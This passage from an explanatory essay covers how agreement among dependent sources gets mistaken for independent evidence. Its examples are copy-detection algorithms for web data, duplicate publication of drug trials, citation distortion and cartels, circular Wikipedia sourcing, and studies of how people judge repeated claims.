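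Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu did this in 2007 with an algorithm called TruthFinder. It starts by giving every site the same trust score. It then computes the confidence of each fact from the trust scores of the sites that state it, resets each site's trust to the average confidence of its facts, and repeats the two steps until the scores settle. A fact's confidence is the probability that at least one of its sites is right, assuming the sites make errors independently. If five sites each have a trust score of 0.9, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.1⁵, so the confidence is 99.999%.

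Yin, Han and Yu knew that this was too high, partly because sites copy one another, and added a damping factor of 0.3. Without it, each additional site with a trust of 0.9 would divide the chance of error by ten. With it, each such site only doubles the odds that the fact is true, so five sites give odds of about 32 to 1, or 97%. But the factor is the same for five sites that did their own research and for five copies of one site. It also only slows the growth in confidence. Twenty copies would still give odds of about a million to one.

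Copying can do more damage in a method like this than in a plain vote. Copies agree with one another, which raises the method's confidence in their facts. That raises its trust in the copying sites, which gives their other facts more weight. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example in which five sites list the employers of five computer scientists. Only site A is right about all of them. Sites D and E copied from C, and E introduced an error of its own.

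| Researcher | Site A | Site B | Site C | Site D | Site E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

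A majority vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. TruthFinder does too, because it concludes that everything on site C is true.

### Shared errors as evidence of copying

Sites A and B agree on three of the five researchers, and C and E agree on four, so counting agreements does little to distinguish the honest pair from the copiers. But A and B agree only on correct answers, while C and E share three mistakes. Scholars who study manuscripts have long used this difference. In the method associated with the nineteenth-century philologist Karl Lachmann, two manuscripts that share errors probably descend from a common ancestor that contained them. Shared correct readings are weak evidence of this, because any manuscript may have preserved them from the author's original. Scholars also discount mistakes that two scribes could easily make independently, such as skipping a line between two identical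 words.

Dong and colleagues turned this principle into a probability calculation. False stories had recently spread from source to source, among them the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and the supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines, as Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues noted in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*. Sites seldom say where they got their data, so the calculation relies only on the values they publish. It uses three quantities:

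- ε, the error rate, is the probability that a value is false when a site finds it independently.
- n is the number of false values that an item could have, all of them equally likely.
- c is the probability that a copying site copied any particular value instead of finding it independently.

If two independent sites both give a value for the same item, both are right with probability (1 − ε)². Each gives any particular false value with probability ε/n, so they give the same false value with probability n × (ε/n)² = ε²/n. In all other cases their values differ.

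Now suppose that one site copies from the other. With probability c it copied this value, so the two match, and the shared value is true with probability 1 − ε and false with probability ε. With probability 1 − c it found the value itself, and the probabilities for independent sites apply. The three outcomes therefore have these probabilities:

- same true value: c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)²
- same false value: cε + (1 − c)ε²/n
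- different values: (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − ε)² − ε²/n]

With an error rate of 0.2, ten false values and a copying probability of 0.8, the figures are as follows.

| What the two sites give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | × 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.004 | 0.161 | × 40 |
| Different values | 0.356 | 0.071 | × 0.2 |

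A shared error is strong evidence of copying because independent sites rarely make the same one. Each site has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and if both are wrong, they pick the same one of ten false values only a tenth of the time. The program multiplies the prior odds of copying by the factor for each item. The next table shows the results for two sites that both cover ten items, starting from the 20% chance of copying that Dong and colleagues used in their experiments.

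| Same true value | Same false value | Different values | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 4% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 61% |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 59% |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 98% |

Ten shared true values raise suspicion, because two independent sites that are each right 80% of the time would, on average, disagree on three or four of the ten items. The pairs in the first and last rows both agree on eight of the ten items and differ only in how many of the shared values are false.

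### Finding the truth and the copiers together

The calculation requires knowing which values are true, which is what the program is meant to determine. Dong and colleagues solve this by repeating the estimates. The program estimates how likely each pair of sites is to be linked by copying, uses those estimates to discount votes, picks the winning values, and then uses those values to estimate the copying again.

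To discount the votes for a value, the program takes the sites that give it one at a time. The first gets a full vote. Each later site gets a vote equal to the estimated probability that it found the value without copying from any site already counted:

vote of S = Π (1 − c × P(S, T)), over the sites T already counted

P(S, T) is the probability that S and T are linked by copying. If three sites agree, each pair has a 0.4 chance of being linked, and c is 0.8, then their votes are 1, 0.68 and 0.46, for a total of 2.14. The exact count, which considers every possible pattern of copying, is 2.08. The shortcut's total is never less than the exact count or more than 1.5 times it. If the links are certain and c is still 0.8, the votes are 1, 0.2, 0.04 and so on, and their total stays below 1.25 however many copies there are.

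In the example of the computer scientists, the program cannot yet tell true values from false ones in the first round, so it treats all heavy agreement as a sign of copying. It puts the probability of copying at 0.87 for A and B and 0.99 for every pair among C, D and E. The two votes for Google as Halevy's employer shrink to 1.3 and the three for Washington to 1.24, so Google narrowly wins. Microsoft Research wins for DeWitt as well. In the second round, A and B share only values that the program now rates as true, and their probability of copying drops to 0.18. C, D and E still share false values, so theirs stays high. Google's total rises to 1.85 and Washington's only to 1.25. The program now has four of the five employers right. It still gets Carey's wrong, because BEA has 1.25 votes while UC Irvine and AT&T have one each.

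Estimating each site's accuracy fixes the last error. A site's accuracy A is the average probability that its values are true, and the program multiplies the site's vote by ln(nA/(1 − A)), where n is the number of false values. If n is 10, a site that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 4.5, and one that is right half the time gets 2.3. In the example, the program gradually raises its estimate for site A to 0.97, lowers those for C and D to 0.40, and settles on UC Irvine in the fourth round. With accuracy estimates, the procedure no longer always reaches a stable answer. It can switch back and forth between answers, and the program stops when it detects this.

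Accuracy also helps to show who copied from whom, as Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) discuss in *Data Fusion*. Suppose one bookshop has correct information for 90% of its books and another for only 50%, but the second is correct for 90% of the books that both list. The second probably copied those entries from the first, since they are as accurate as the first shop's entries usually are and much more accurate than its own usually are.

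### Tests on bookshops, and on stock and flight data

Dong and colleagues tested the method on listings from AbeBooks, a site where many bookshops sell. The data covered 1,263 computer-science books and 877 shops. On average, each book had about 19 listings and four different versions of its author list. For 100 randomly chosen books, they compared each method's answer with the names on the cover.

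| Method | Correct author lists out of 100 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 71 | 0.2 |
| TruthFinder, ignoring similar spellings | 71 | 0.5 |
| TruthFinder | 83 | 11.6 |
| Accuracy of shops only | 79 | 1.1 |
| Copying only | 83 | 28.3 |
| Accuracy and copying | 87 | 185.8 |
| Accuracy, copying and similar spellings | 89 | 197.5 |

Accounting for copying brought the largest single gain over the plain vote. The full method beat TruthFinder by six books, but the test covered only 100. In a wider comparison, the combined accuracy-and-copying method and the plain vote disagreed on 143 books. The team checked all of these by hand and found the combined method right on 119 and the vote right on 15.

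The program flagged 508 pairs of shops as probably linked by copying. The team had no record of who had copied, so the test shows better author lists but does not directly confirm the links. The ten shops that the program identified as most copied were not especially reliable as a group, and a plain vote among them got only 58% of the author lists right.

Dong and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew which sites had copied from which. When 80% of the sites were copiers, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying, including TruthFinder with its damping factor, did worse than a plain vote. The copy-detecting methods did best, and when there were no copiers they did no worse than voting. When copiers copied 80% of their values, setting c, the assumed share of values a copier copies, to 0.2 reduced precision sharply, but letting the program re-estimate c in each round largely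 solved the problem.

The 2015 article also cites a 2013 comparison, by Xian Li and others, of methods for combining conflicting data on stocks and flights. That comparison also found advantages in considering accuracy and copying together.

Dong and colleagues also simulated deliberate deception. They took 25 ordinary sites, five of them independent, and added a group of sites that all gave the same false value for chosen items. The other sites in the group copied the rest of one lead site's values to varying degrees. The researchers then counted how many sites the group needed for its false values to be accepted as true.

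| Lead site's error rate on other items | Share of values the others copy | Items to falsify | Sites needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 50% | All | 1 | More than 1,000 |
| 50% | 80% | 1 | About 500 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 6 |
| 0 | 80% | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 80% | 5 | More than 700 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | At most 100 |

A thousand exact copies could not make the method accept a false value for one item, but six sites that copied only half their data could, because differences in the rest of their data made them look independent. Anyone who knows how the method works can easily create such differences by inventing unrelated data.

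### Limits of the method

Copying from an accurate site is hard to detect because it leaves few shared errors. If the original is wrong about 1% of its items and the copier takes 80% of its values from it, the two will share on average fewer than one error per hundred items. Shared truths are weak evidence too. At an error rate of 1%, a hundred of them multiply the odds of copying by only about 2.2. The shops on AbeBooks were easier to study because they made many mistakes. Among the 46 shops that listed more than ten of the 100 checked books, the average shop had 54% of the author lists right.

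The factor of 40 also depends on the assumption that all false values are equally likely. Popular misconceptions and outdated facts violate this assumption, as trivial scribal slips do for manuscripts. If one of the ten false values attracts half of all errors and the other nine split the rest equally, two independent sites that are both wrong will agree 28% of the time instead of 10%, and a shared error will multiply the odds of copying by about 15. Dong and colleagues offer a version of the model that uses the actual spread of false values, but it requires an estimate of that spread.

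Two sites may share errors because both copied from a third that is missing from the data. The calculation will usually still link them. If each took 80% of its values from the hidden site, both copied the same item 64% of the time, and with the earlier settings a shared error still multiplies the odds of copying by 32. In one simulation, Dong and colleagues removed the accurate sites that most copiers had used, and the precision of the results did not change. The program would treat one of the two remaining sites as the source of the other, which has little effect on the vote count but misidentifies where the information came from.

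Sources can also share mistakes without copying. Two programs that extract facts from web pages with the same faulty rule will misread the same pages in the same way. Other sources overlap less than chance would predict because they cover different subjects, so a claim's absence from one site is no evidence against it. In 2014, Ravali Pochampally, Dong and others proposed a method that handles both kinds of correlation instead of looking only for copying.

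Comparing every pair of sites is slow. The 877 bookshops form about 385,000 pairs, and a million sites would form 500 billion. On the AbeBooks data, the method that used both accuracy and copying took more than 900 times as long as a plain vote. In 2015 Xian Li, Dong and others reduced the work with an index that lists the sites giving each value, so the program can start with the values that are the strongest evidence of copying, such as rare errors. They reported that the index cut copy-detection time by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Broder and colleagues had similarly sorted shingles to avoid comparing every pair of pages.

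Running the method faster does not help when two sites have too little in common to compare. Fewer than 1% of the pairs of bookshops (2,916) had at least ten books in common. The method also needs structured data, in which sites give values for the same items, such as the author of a given book. Because it compares values and ignores wording, it could in principle link a rewrite to its source through a mistake that both contain. For a news article or blog post, a program would first have to turn the sentences into items and values, and the program's errors could look like signs of copying. Even then, two articles about one accident might share only three or four facts, all of them correct, leaving no shared mistake to suggest copying.

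## Duplicate trials, citation loops and citation cartels in science, from 1997

Scientists usually state who collected their data and cite the earlier work they rely on, whereas programs that look for copied data on the web have to infer its source. Readers can still mistake one body of scientific evidence for several, because scientists sometimes publish the same data more than once, and papers can cite one another's statements without adding any data. Some groups also trade citations to raise their own standing.

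### The ondansetron trials

Anaesthetists give ondansetron to prevent vomiting after surgery. While reviewing trials of the drug, Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, found that one large trial had been published three times. They then searched for every full report of a randomised trial of the drug for this use, and found that nine trials had produced 23 publications. The 14 extra reports made up 17% of all the reports and 28% of the patient data. Four pairs of reports were almost identical but had no authors in common. Only one paper acknowledged that its data had appeared before.

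To measure the effect of these duplicates, they pooled the reports that compared a 4 mg intravenous dose with a placebo. They expressed the benefit as the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must receive the drug to prevent vomiting in one of them. A lower number means a more effective drug. The last column of the table converts it to patients spared vomiting per hundred treated.

| Reports pooled | Number of reports | Number needed to treat (95% confidence interval) | Patients spared per 100 |
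|---|---|---|---|
| Trials published once | 16 | 9.5 (6.9 to 15) | 10.5 |
| Trials published repeatedly, each counted once | 3 | 3.9 (3.3 to 4.8) | 25.6 |
| All trials, each counted once | 19 | 6.4 (5.3 to 7.9) | 15.6 |
| All reports, including duplicates | 25 | 4.9 (4.4 to 5.6) | 20.4 |

Tramèr and colleagues reported a 23% overestimate, which is how much including the duplicates lowered the number needed to treat. Measured in patients spared per hundred, the overestimate is 31%.

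The three trials that appeared repeatedly were the ones with much larger effects, so each extra report moved the pooled estimate in the drug's favour. The confidence interval also narrowed around the wrong value and excluded the correct figure of 6.4. If trials had been republished regardless of their results, the duplicates would still have made the estimate look too precise, but they would not have pushed it in any particular direction.

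Comparing the wording of papers may miss such duplicates, since authors can change the names on a paper, translate it or add new data. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology*, an article from 2026, lists other signs that papers share patients, such as the same trial registration number, overlapping recruitment periods, similar sample sizes and matching eligibility criteria. Cochrane, an organisation that produces reviews of medical evidence, requires its reviewers to group all reports of a study and analyse them as one study. Language models that summarise medical papers can give one trial too much weight when several papers report it.

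### Reviews that share trials

The same problem arises in overviews, which combine the findings of several systematic reviews on one question. Two reviews may cover many of the same trials, and an overview that pools their results then counts those trials twice. Lunny, Pieper and colleagues (2021), in *Managing overlap of primary study results across systematic reviews*, warn that this overstates the number of patients and makes the result look more precise than it is. *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews* explains why. Pooling methods weight each result by the inverse of its variance and treat every entry as new information. If an overview enters one result four times, the confidence interval becomes half as wide, even though no more patients have been studied.

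Authors of overviews often measure the overlap with the corrected covered area, which Pieper and colleagues proposed in 2014. They draw up a table with a row for each trial and a column for each review, and mark which reviews include which trials. The corrected covered area is

(N − r) / (rc − r)

where N is the number of marks, r the number of distinct trials and c the number of reviews. Suppose three reviews cover five trials between them.

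| Trial | Review A | Review B | Review C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | X |
| 2 | X | X | |
| 3 | X | | X |
| 4 | X | | |
| 5 | | X | |

The table has nine marks. Five are the first appearances of the five trials, so four are repeats. Each trial could have appeared in two more reviews, so ten repeats were possible, and the corrected covered area is 4/10, or 40%. It is 0% if the reviews share no trials and 100% if they all cover the same ones. *Effectiveness of lasers in managing dentine hypersensitivity*, an overview of dental treatments, gives the usual scale, on which up to 5% is slight overlap, 6–10% moderate, 11–15% high and above 15% very high.

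*Operative Versus Non-Operative Management for Pancreatic Trauma*, an overview of six reviews, counted 137 entries for 95 distinct studies. The overlap, measured as corrected covered area, is 42/475, or 8.8%, which is only moderate. Yet 16 of the 17 studies in one review were also in another of the six, so it added at most one study of its own.

The measure also doesn't account for trial size. If six reviews include 20 trials each and the only overlap is one trial that appears in all six, the corrected covered area is 0.9%, even if that trial has more patients than all the others together. The measure also counts two covert reports of one trial as two trials unless someone has noticed that they describe the same trial.

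### How citation turned a hypothesis into a fact

Papers can also multiply a claim without repeating any data. Steven Greenberg's *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (BMJ, 2009) followed one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The claim was that patients' muscles produce beta-amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the muscles. Greenberg mapped the citations among the English-language papers on the claim in PubMed, an index of medical literature.

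According to results quoted by Good Authority, a political science website, the network had 242 papers and 675 citations, and 220,553 citation paths supported the claim. A citation path is a chain in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. The number of paths grows much faster than the number of papers. If ten papers appear one after another and each cites all the earlier ones, they contain 45 citations but 1,013 paths. Of these, 511 lead back to the first paper, which may be the only one with any data.

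Greenberg found very little evidence behind the 220,553 citation paths. The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog on academic publishing, noted that four of the most authoritative papers in the network came from one laboratory, and that two of those used the same data without citing each other. The four papers therefore represent at most three sets of data.

Three kinds of distortion made the claim look better supported than it was. Authors tended not to cite papers whose data weakened or contradicted it. Papers with no data on the question kept repeating the claim, which Greenberg called amplification. And some authors cited suggestions as findings. For example, one paper might suggest that the protein could injure muscle, and a later paper might cite it as having shown that it does. Greenberg found the same distortions in grant applications, where some researchers used the claim to justify their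 funding requests.

Greenberg's study covers one claim, so it can't show how common such networks are, and it doesn't prove the claim false. It does show that a reader who counted supporting papers would find a large literature in agreement, even though the references kept leading back to the same few experiments.

### Circular sourcing through Wikipedia

A paper normally cites only earlier work, but a Wikipedia article can change at any time, so it can cite a newspaper article that took its information from Wikipedia. Eric Randall described such a case in the *New Yorker* in 2014. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited the entry on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as a "Brazilian aardvark". Breves gave no source because he had made the name up after he and his brother mistook coatis for aardvarks on a trip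 to Brazil.

The nickname then appeared in the *Independent*, the *Daily Mail*, a University of Chicago Press book and hundreds of other places. By 2014 the Wikipedia entry cited a 2010 *Telegraph* article as evidence for it. A reader who checked the reference would have found a national newspaper that agreed with Wikipedia. Randall found no mention of the name on Google from before the edit.

Dates can expose this kind of loop because Wikipedia keeps a public history of every change. If a statement entered the article in 2008 and the oldest source for it dates from 2010, the source may have copied the statement. The later date doesn't prove copying, because an independent source can also appear after the edit. Once people had read the nickname and started using it, later writers could truthfully report that some people call the animal a Brazilian aardvark.

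### Citation cartels

Journals have a financial reason to seek citations. Clarivate publishes an impact factor for each journal every year. Its *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) defines this score as the number of citations a journal received in one year to items from the previous two years, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. A journal with 100 such articles and 200 citations has an impact factor of 2. If a single review elsewhere then cites all 100 articles, the impact factor rises to 3. Many institutions judge researchers partly by the impact factors of the journals they publish in.

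The term "citation cartel" goes back to Georg Franck's 1999 essay in *Science* on how scientists compete for attention. It now refers to groups of authors or journals that cite one another far more than their subject matter explains. Like the link schemes that raise a web page's ranking, a cartel makes a few people's decisions look like wide approval.

Citation cartels are hard to tell from normal groups of specialists. Fister, Fister and Perc (2016), in *Toward the Discovery of Citation Cartels in Citation Networks*, proposed looking for authors who cite one another disproportionately more than they cite others working on the same subject. According to *Mining the online infosphere* (2021), their method combines three networks, which record citations between papers, co-authorship, and how often each author cites each other author. A database query then picks out groups of authors whose mutual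 citations exceed a set threshold. The result depends on the threshold chosen, and a close-knit research community could also exceed it.

Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, calculated how many citations to expect between two journals. They used 48,821 journals in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers, and first grouped the journals by how they cite one another, which roughly reproduces research fields. The expected number of citations from journal i to journal j is

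(citations from i's field to j's field) × (i's share of all citations its field gives) × (j's share of all citations its field receives)

Suppose the journals in a field cite one another 10,000 times a year. If one journal makes 5% of those citations and another receives 2%, the expected number of citations from the first to the second is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 10. Under the random model that Kojaku and colleagues used, a count of 15 or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so their program would not flag a count of 15. A count of 60 would practically never occur by chance. The program treats a count as excessive if it is statistically significant at the 1% level, after correcting for the number of pairs tested, and if more than half of the citations from the first journal to the second fall in the two years used to calculate the impact factor.

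The program, called CIDRE, then looks for groups of journals. It keeps a journal in a group only if at least 15% of the citations it gives, or at least 15% of those it receives, are excessive citations exchanged with other members. Removing one journal can push another below 15%, so the program repeats the check until no more journals drop out. Finally, it discards groups with 50 or fewer citations among their members.

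### How CIDRE fared against suspended journals

CIDRE found 184 groups between 2010 and 2019, with an average of four journals each. No one has a complete list of real cartels, so Kojaku and colleagues compared these groups with 22 groups of journals that Clarivate and its predecessor had suspended from the rankings for citing one another excessively. CIDRE detected 12 of the 22, ten of them in data from before the year the company identified them. Three standard programs for finding communities in networks detected none of the 22, because they look for whole research fields.

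CIDRE missed some groups because of gaps in the data. In one suspended group, two papers had supplied most of the suspicious citations, but the database had dropped both after they were retracted. When the team restored the papers, CIDRE found the group.

The program also flagged 159 groups that Clarivate had not suspended. In 58% of these, a single paper or author supplied more than a fifth of the citations within the group. In another 12%, more than a fifth went to a single paper or author, and in 16% the journals shared at least one editor.

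Some of these had innocent explanations. The *Keats-Shelley Journal* publishes a yearly bibliography of its subject. The 2016 bibliography ran to 42 pages, 40 of them references, and cited seven literature journals 119 times. Without those citations, the seven journals' impact factors would have been at least 57% lower. In another group, two crystallography journals required authors who used a certain program to cite the paper describing it. This requirement brought the paper 594 citations in a year and raised its journal's impact factor.

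Other cases look less innocent. Two mathematics journals had the same chief editor. In 2019, 52 of the 150 papers in one cited recent papers in the other, and 84% of those 52 papers' authors had never cited that other journal before.

A requirement to cite can also benefit the people who impose it. Two journals in a group of three surgery journals required authors to cite a guideline for writing case reports published in the third, the *International Journal of Surgery*. The guideline's author was an editor of the third journal and of one of the other two. In 2019 the guideline received 483 citations from the two journals, and a new version had begun to count towards the impact factor just as the old one stopped. In March 2026 Retraction Watch, a site that reports on problems in scientific publishing, found that mandatory citation of reporting guidelines had inflated the journal's impact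 factor. About a week later, Clarivate stopped adding new articles from a collection of surgery journals, including a top-ranked title, to its Web of Science index (Retraction Watch, 2026).

When citations are used as evidence, the number of separate decisions behind them matters more than the editors' motives. The 119 citations from the Keats-Shelley bibliography reflect one compiler's decision to list everything on the subject. The 594 citations to the crystallography paper show that many people used the program, but not that they thought the paper was good, because the journals required them to cite it. Bharat and Henzinger's weighting of links from one host would reduce the influence of the bibliography, but not that of the 483 citations, which came from many papers by different authors.

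### Suppressed journals and the specialist's defence

When Clarivate finds that unusual citation patterns have distorted a journal's ranking, it withholds the journal's impact factor for a year. It did this to 33 journals in 2020, 10 in 2021 and three in 2022, according to Retraction Watch (2024). Retraction Watch (2025) gives four for 2023, 17 for 2024 and 20 for 2025. In July 2026 Nandita Quaderi, editor-in-chief of Web of Science, told Zhang Nan (2026) of *China Science Daily* that the number for 2026 was eight. The 2026 rankings cover 22,643 journals, according to Clarivate's *Advancing transparency and responsible journal evaluation* (2026), so the eight are about one in 2,800.

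These numbers are a poor measure of how common the practice is. Clarivate changed its test for self-citation in 2020, and the rise in 2024 came partly from adding 7,200 journals to the rankings. Most suppressions are also unrelated to cartels. Of the 20 journals in 2025, 16 were suppressed for citing themselves too much and four for citation stacking, Clarivate's term for one journal citing another at an unusually high rate. CIDRE found seven suspicious groups in the 2019 data, where Clarivate had reported none.

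Publishers of suppressed journals often reply that specialists naturally cite one another. In 2025 Clarivate suppressed *Chemical Methodologies* because of citations from *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*, a Wiley journal. Sami Sajjadifar, whose company publishes *Chemical Methodologies*, attributed the citations to "genuine scientific overlap in research scope" and to recent breakthroughs. He denied any ties to Wiley or its journal. Wiley said its own investigation had found no integrity problems, and appealed.

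Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) allows a partial check. Citations from the Wiley journal made up 17% of those that counted towards the other journal's impact factor, which a close match in subject could explain. But 87% of all the Wiley journal's citations to the other went to papers from the two years that count, and overlap in subject alone does not explain why authors would so rarely cite older work. Recent breakthroughs might explain it, though other chemistry journals would then probably cite the same new papers.

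Clarivate doesn't suppress new journals for stacking, since citations to them can only go to recent papers. It tries to allow for specialism by comparing each journal with others in its subject category, but a category may be much broader than a specialism. CIDRE has a similar weakness. If it places two journals on a narrow topic in a large field, its estimate of the normal number of citations between them will be too low, and it may flag normal ones. Kojaku and colleagues accept that shared geography, habits of returning citations and editors' preferences can also produce suspicious groups, and recommend that experts make the final judgement. Clarivate doesn't accuse journals of wrongdoing when it suppresses them. Davis (2016), in *Visualizing Citation Cartels*, wrote that maps of citations may reveal gaming but that "proving intention is a different story".

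Comparing pairs of journals also misses citations that a seller spreads across many journals. Paper mills are businesses that produce fake research papers and sell authorship. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, and colleagues used a language model to look for signs of paper-mill work in 33,159 articles from 20 prominent cancer journals. Xu Yue (2026) of *China Science Daily* reported that the model flagged 4,085 articles, or 12.3%, and that these were cited up to twice as often as the rest and tended to cite one another. Barnett thinks buyers get the citations as part of the purchase. Some of the flagged papers are probably genuine, since the model is known to produce false alarms, but Barnett argues that these are too few to change the overall pattern.

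### From citation counts to search results and chatbots

Suppressing a journal's impact factor does not remove the citations behind it. The journal normally stays in Web of Science, and search engines that count citations themselves may still count them. Since 2025 Clarivate has excluded citations to and from retracted papers from its impact factors, but this only helps once a journal has retracted the paper.

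Google says that its academic search engine, Google Scholar, ranks papers by their text, their authors, where they appeared, and how often and how recently other papers have cited them. In 2009 Jöran Beel and Bela Gipp tested its rankings and found that citation count had the most weight. A paper with inflated citations may therefore rank higher, reach more researchers, and collect real citations.

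Language models show a similar bias towards highly cited papers. In 2024 Andres Algaba and colleagues gave several models, including GPT-4, passages from machine-learning papers with the references removed. They asked the models to suggest what each passage should cite, using only what they had learned in training and no search engine. The models favoured highly cited papers more strongly than the human authors had, even after the team allowed for differences in the cited papers' age, venue, title length and number of authors. The team did not test whether citations from cartels or paper mills have the same effect as ordinary ones.

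## How people weigh agreement among dependent witnesses, from 2001

People, like search engines, have to judge how much agreement counts when sources may have copied one another. Philosophers have argued about when a second person's belief adds evidence beyond the first's, and psychologists have tested how people judge a claim that many others repeat.

### When a follower adds nothing

Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree. One option is to count how many other experts take each side. Goldman objected that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement gives a listener no more reason to believe the guru, however many followers there are. Similarly, a rumour does not become more credible when more people pass it on uncritically.

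Goldman's formal argument uses Bayes' rule. If X and Y both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio of their joint belief is

[P(X believes it | true) / P(X believes it | false)] × [P(Y believes it | X does, true) / P(Y believes it | X does, false)]

The second fraction measures what Y's agreement adds. For a blind follower, who always agrees with X, it is 1/1, so Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y agrees with X 40% of the time whether or not the claim is true, because 0.4/0.4 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X.

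Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. That can happen if Y never relied on X, like a second eyewitness, or if Y tested X's reasons against objections that X had not considered. A small group of experts who work separately may therefore outweigh a larger group who follow one another. The philosopher John Pollock suggested counting experts as independent until there is evidence that they are not. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often share influences.

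### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2006) rejected Goldman's principle in *When experts disagree* and argued that the formal proof depends on "an illegitimate assumption". Coady and Jennifer Lackey (2013) both defended the value of some dependent agreement, since followers may use good judgment in choosing whom to follow.

*Belief Dependence* (Barnett 2019) uses a logic exam to explain Lackey's argument that we can ignore a blindly copied answer without any special rule about dependence. Anna gives one answer, while Beth and Chad give another, but Chad copied from Beth. If Chad checked Beth's answer, or at least made sure that she was good at logic, his agreement counts for something. If he copied blindly, his method was irrational, so Lackey concludes that he is not Beth's equal as a judge and we can ignore him. Barnett replies that a blind copier is right exactly as often as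 the person he copies. Anyone who rates judges by accuracy would have to rate Chad and Beth equally, and would need a special rule about dependence to avoid counting the same answer twice.

The figures from the opening example show where the two sides disagree. In that example, a careful site reports a claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, and the claim starts with a 10% chance of being true. Suppose there are also careless sites, which report a claim half the time whether or not it is true. In the last two rows of the table, the reader thinks the first site is equally likely to be careful or careless.

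| What the later site does | What the reader knows about the first site | Probability after the first report | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats everything | It is careful | 31% | 31% |
| Repeats 40% of reports at random | It is careful | 31% | 31% |
| Checks claims and drops half of the false ones | It is careful | 31% | 47% |
| Copies only careful sites, without checking claims | It is careful | 31% | 31% |
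| Repeats everything | It may be careless | 17% | 17% |
| Copies only careful sites, without checking claims | It may be careless | 17% | 31% |

In the last row, the later site copied the claim entirely from the first, yet its report nearly doubles the probability that the claim is true, because the report is evidence that the first site is careful. Goldman's formal condition still holds here. Once the first site has reported the claim, the later one repeats it with probability 0.62 if the claim is true and 0.29 if it is false, because true reports are more likely to have come from a careful site. But the informal principle that a listener should ignore all but one of a set of totally dependent opinions fails.

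The dispute depends on whether followers check anything, and on whether the listener already knows what they found. Coady and Lackey are right about listeners who are unsure of the source. But if the followers check only the source, even four hundred of them could not raise the probability that the claim is true above 31%, because a carefully run site can still publish a false claim.

Opinions can also depend on one another when nobody has copied. Barnett imagines two ways of telling a chicken's sex, each right 90% of the time. Dawn uses one and says the chicken is female, while millions of people use the other and say it is male. If nobody misapplies either method, the millions count for no more than Dawn, and the chicken is equally likely to be male or female. Barnett therefore calls one opinion completely dependent on another if someone who knew the second could have predicted the first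 with certainty. A site that always reports the majority view of three others adds nothing for a reader who has seen all three.

### One person repeating a claim

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The most common explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Researchers have since found that language models also favour repeated claims.

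In 2007 Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues asked people to estimate how common an opinion was after seeing it once, three times from one person, or three times from three people. According to *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* (Pillai and Fazio, 2024), repetition made opinions seem more widespread even when every repetition came from the same person.

Pillai and Fazio tested whether the number of people or wordings affects belief. In each of three experiments, participants saw 24 news headlines three times each, mixed together. They then rated the truth of those headlines and 12 new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). All the headlines were true.

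| What differed between the repeated headlines | Participants | New headlines | Same wording or same person | Different wordings or people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 262 | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.81 |
| Person sharing them only | 229 | 3.66 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| Both | 227 | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.82 |

Repetition raised the ratings by less than a fifth of a point in most cases, and whether one person or three had shared the headline made no detectable difference. Participants in the third experiment also estimated what percentage of social media users would believe each headline. They guessed 56% for new headlines and 60% for repeated ones, regardless of how many people had shared them.

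Poor memory may explain part of this. In the second experiment, participants thought on average that 1.9 people had shared the headlines that came from one person, and that 2.1 people had shared those that came from three. But even the third of participants who remembered best showed no difference in belief, though their memory was still far from accurate.

### Several articles citing one expert

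Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, studied a case closer to copying on the web: separate articles that rely on one source. Each of their five experiments had 240 American participants in three groups of 80. In the first experiment, two groups read four articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving and one predicting that it would not. The four favourable articles cited four different experts for one group and the same expert for the other. The third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would improve.

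The table shows how much higher each group's average rating was than that of people who read one article on each side.

| Experiment | Four articles, four sources | Four articles, one source |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
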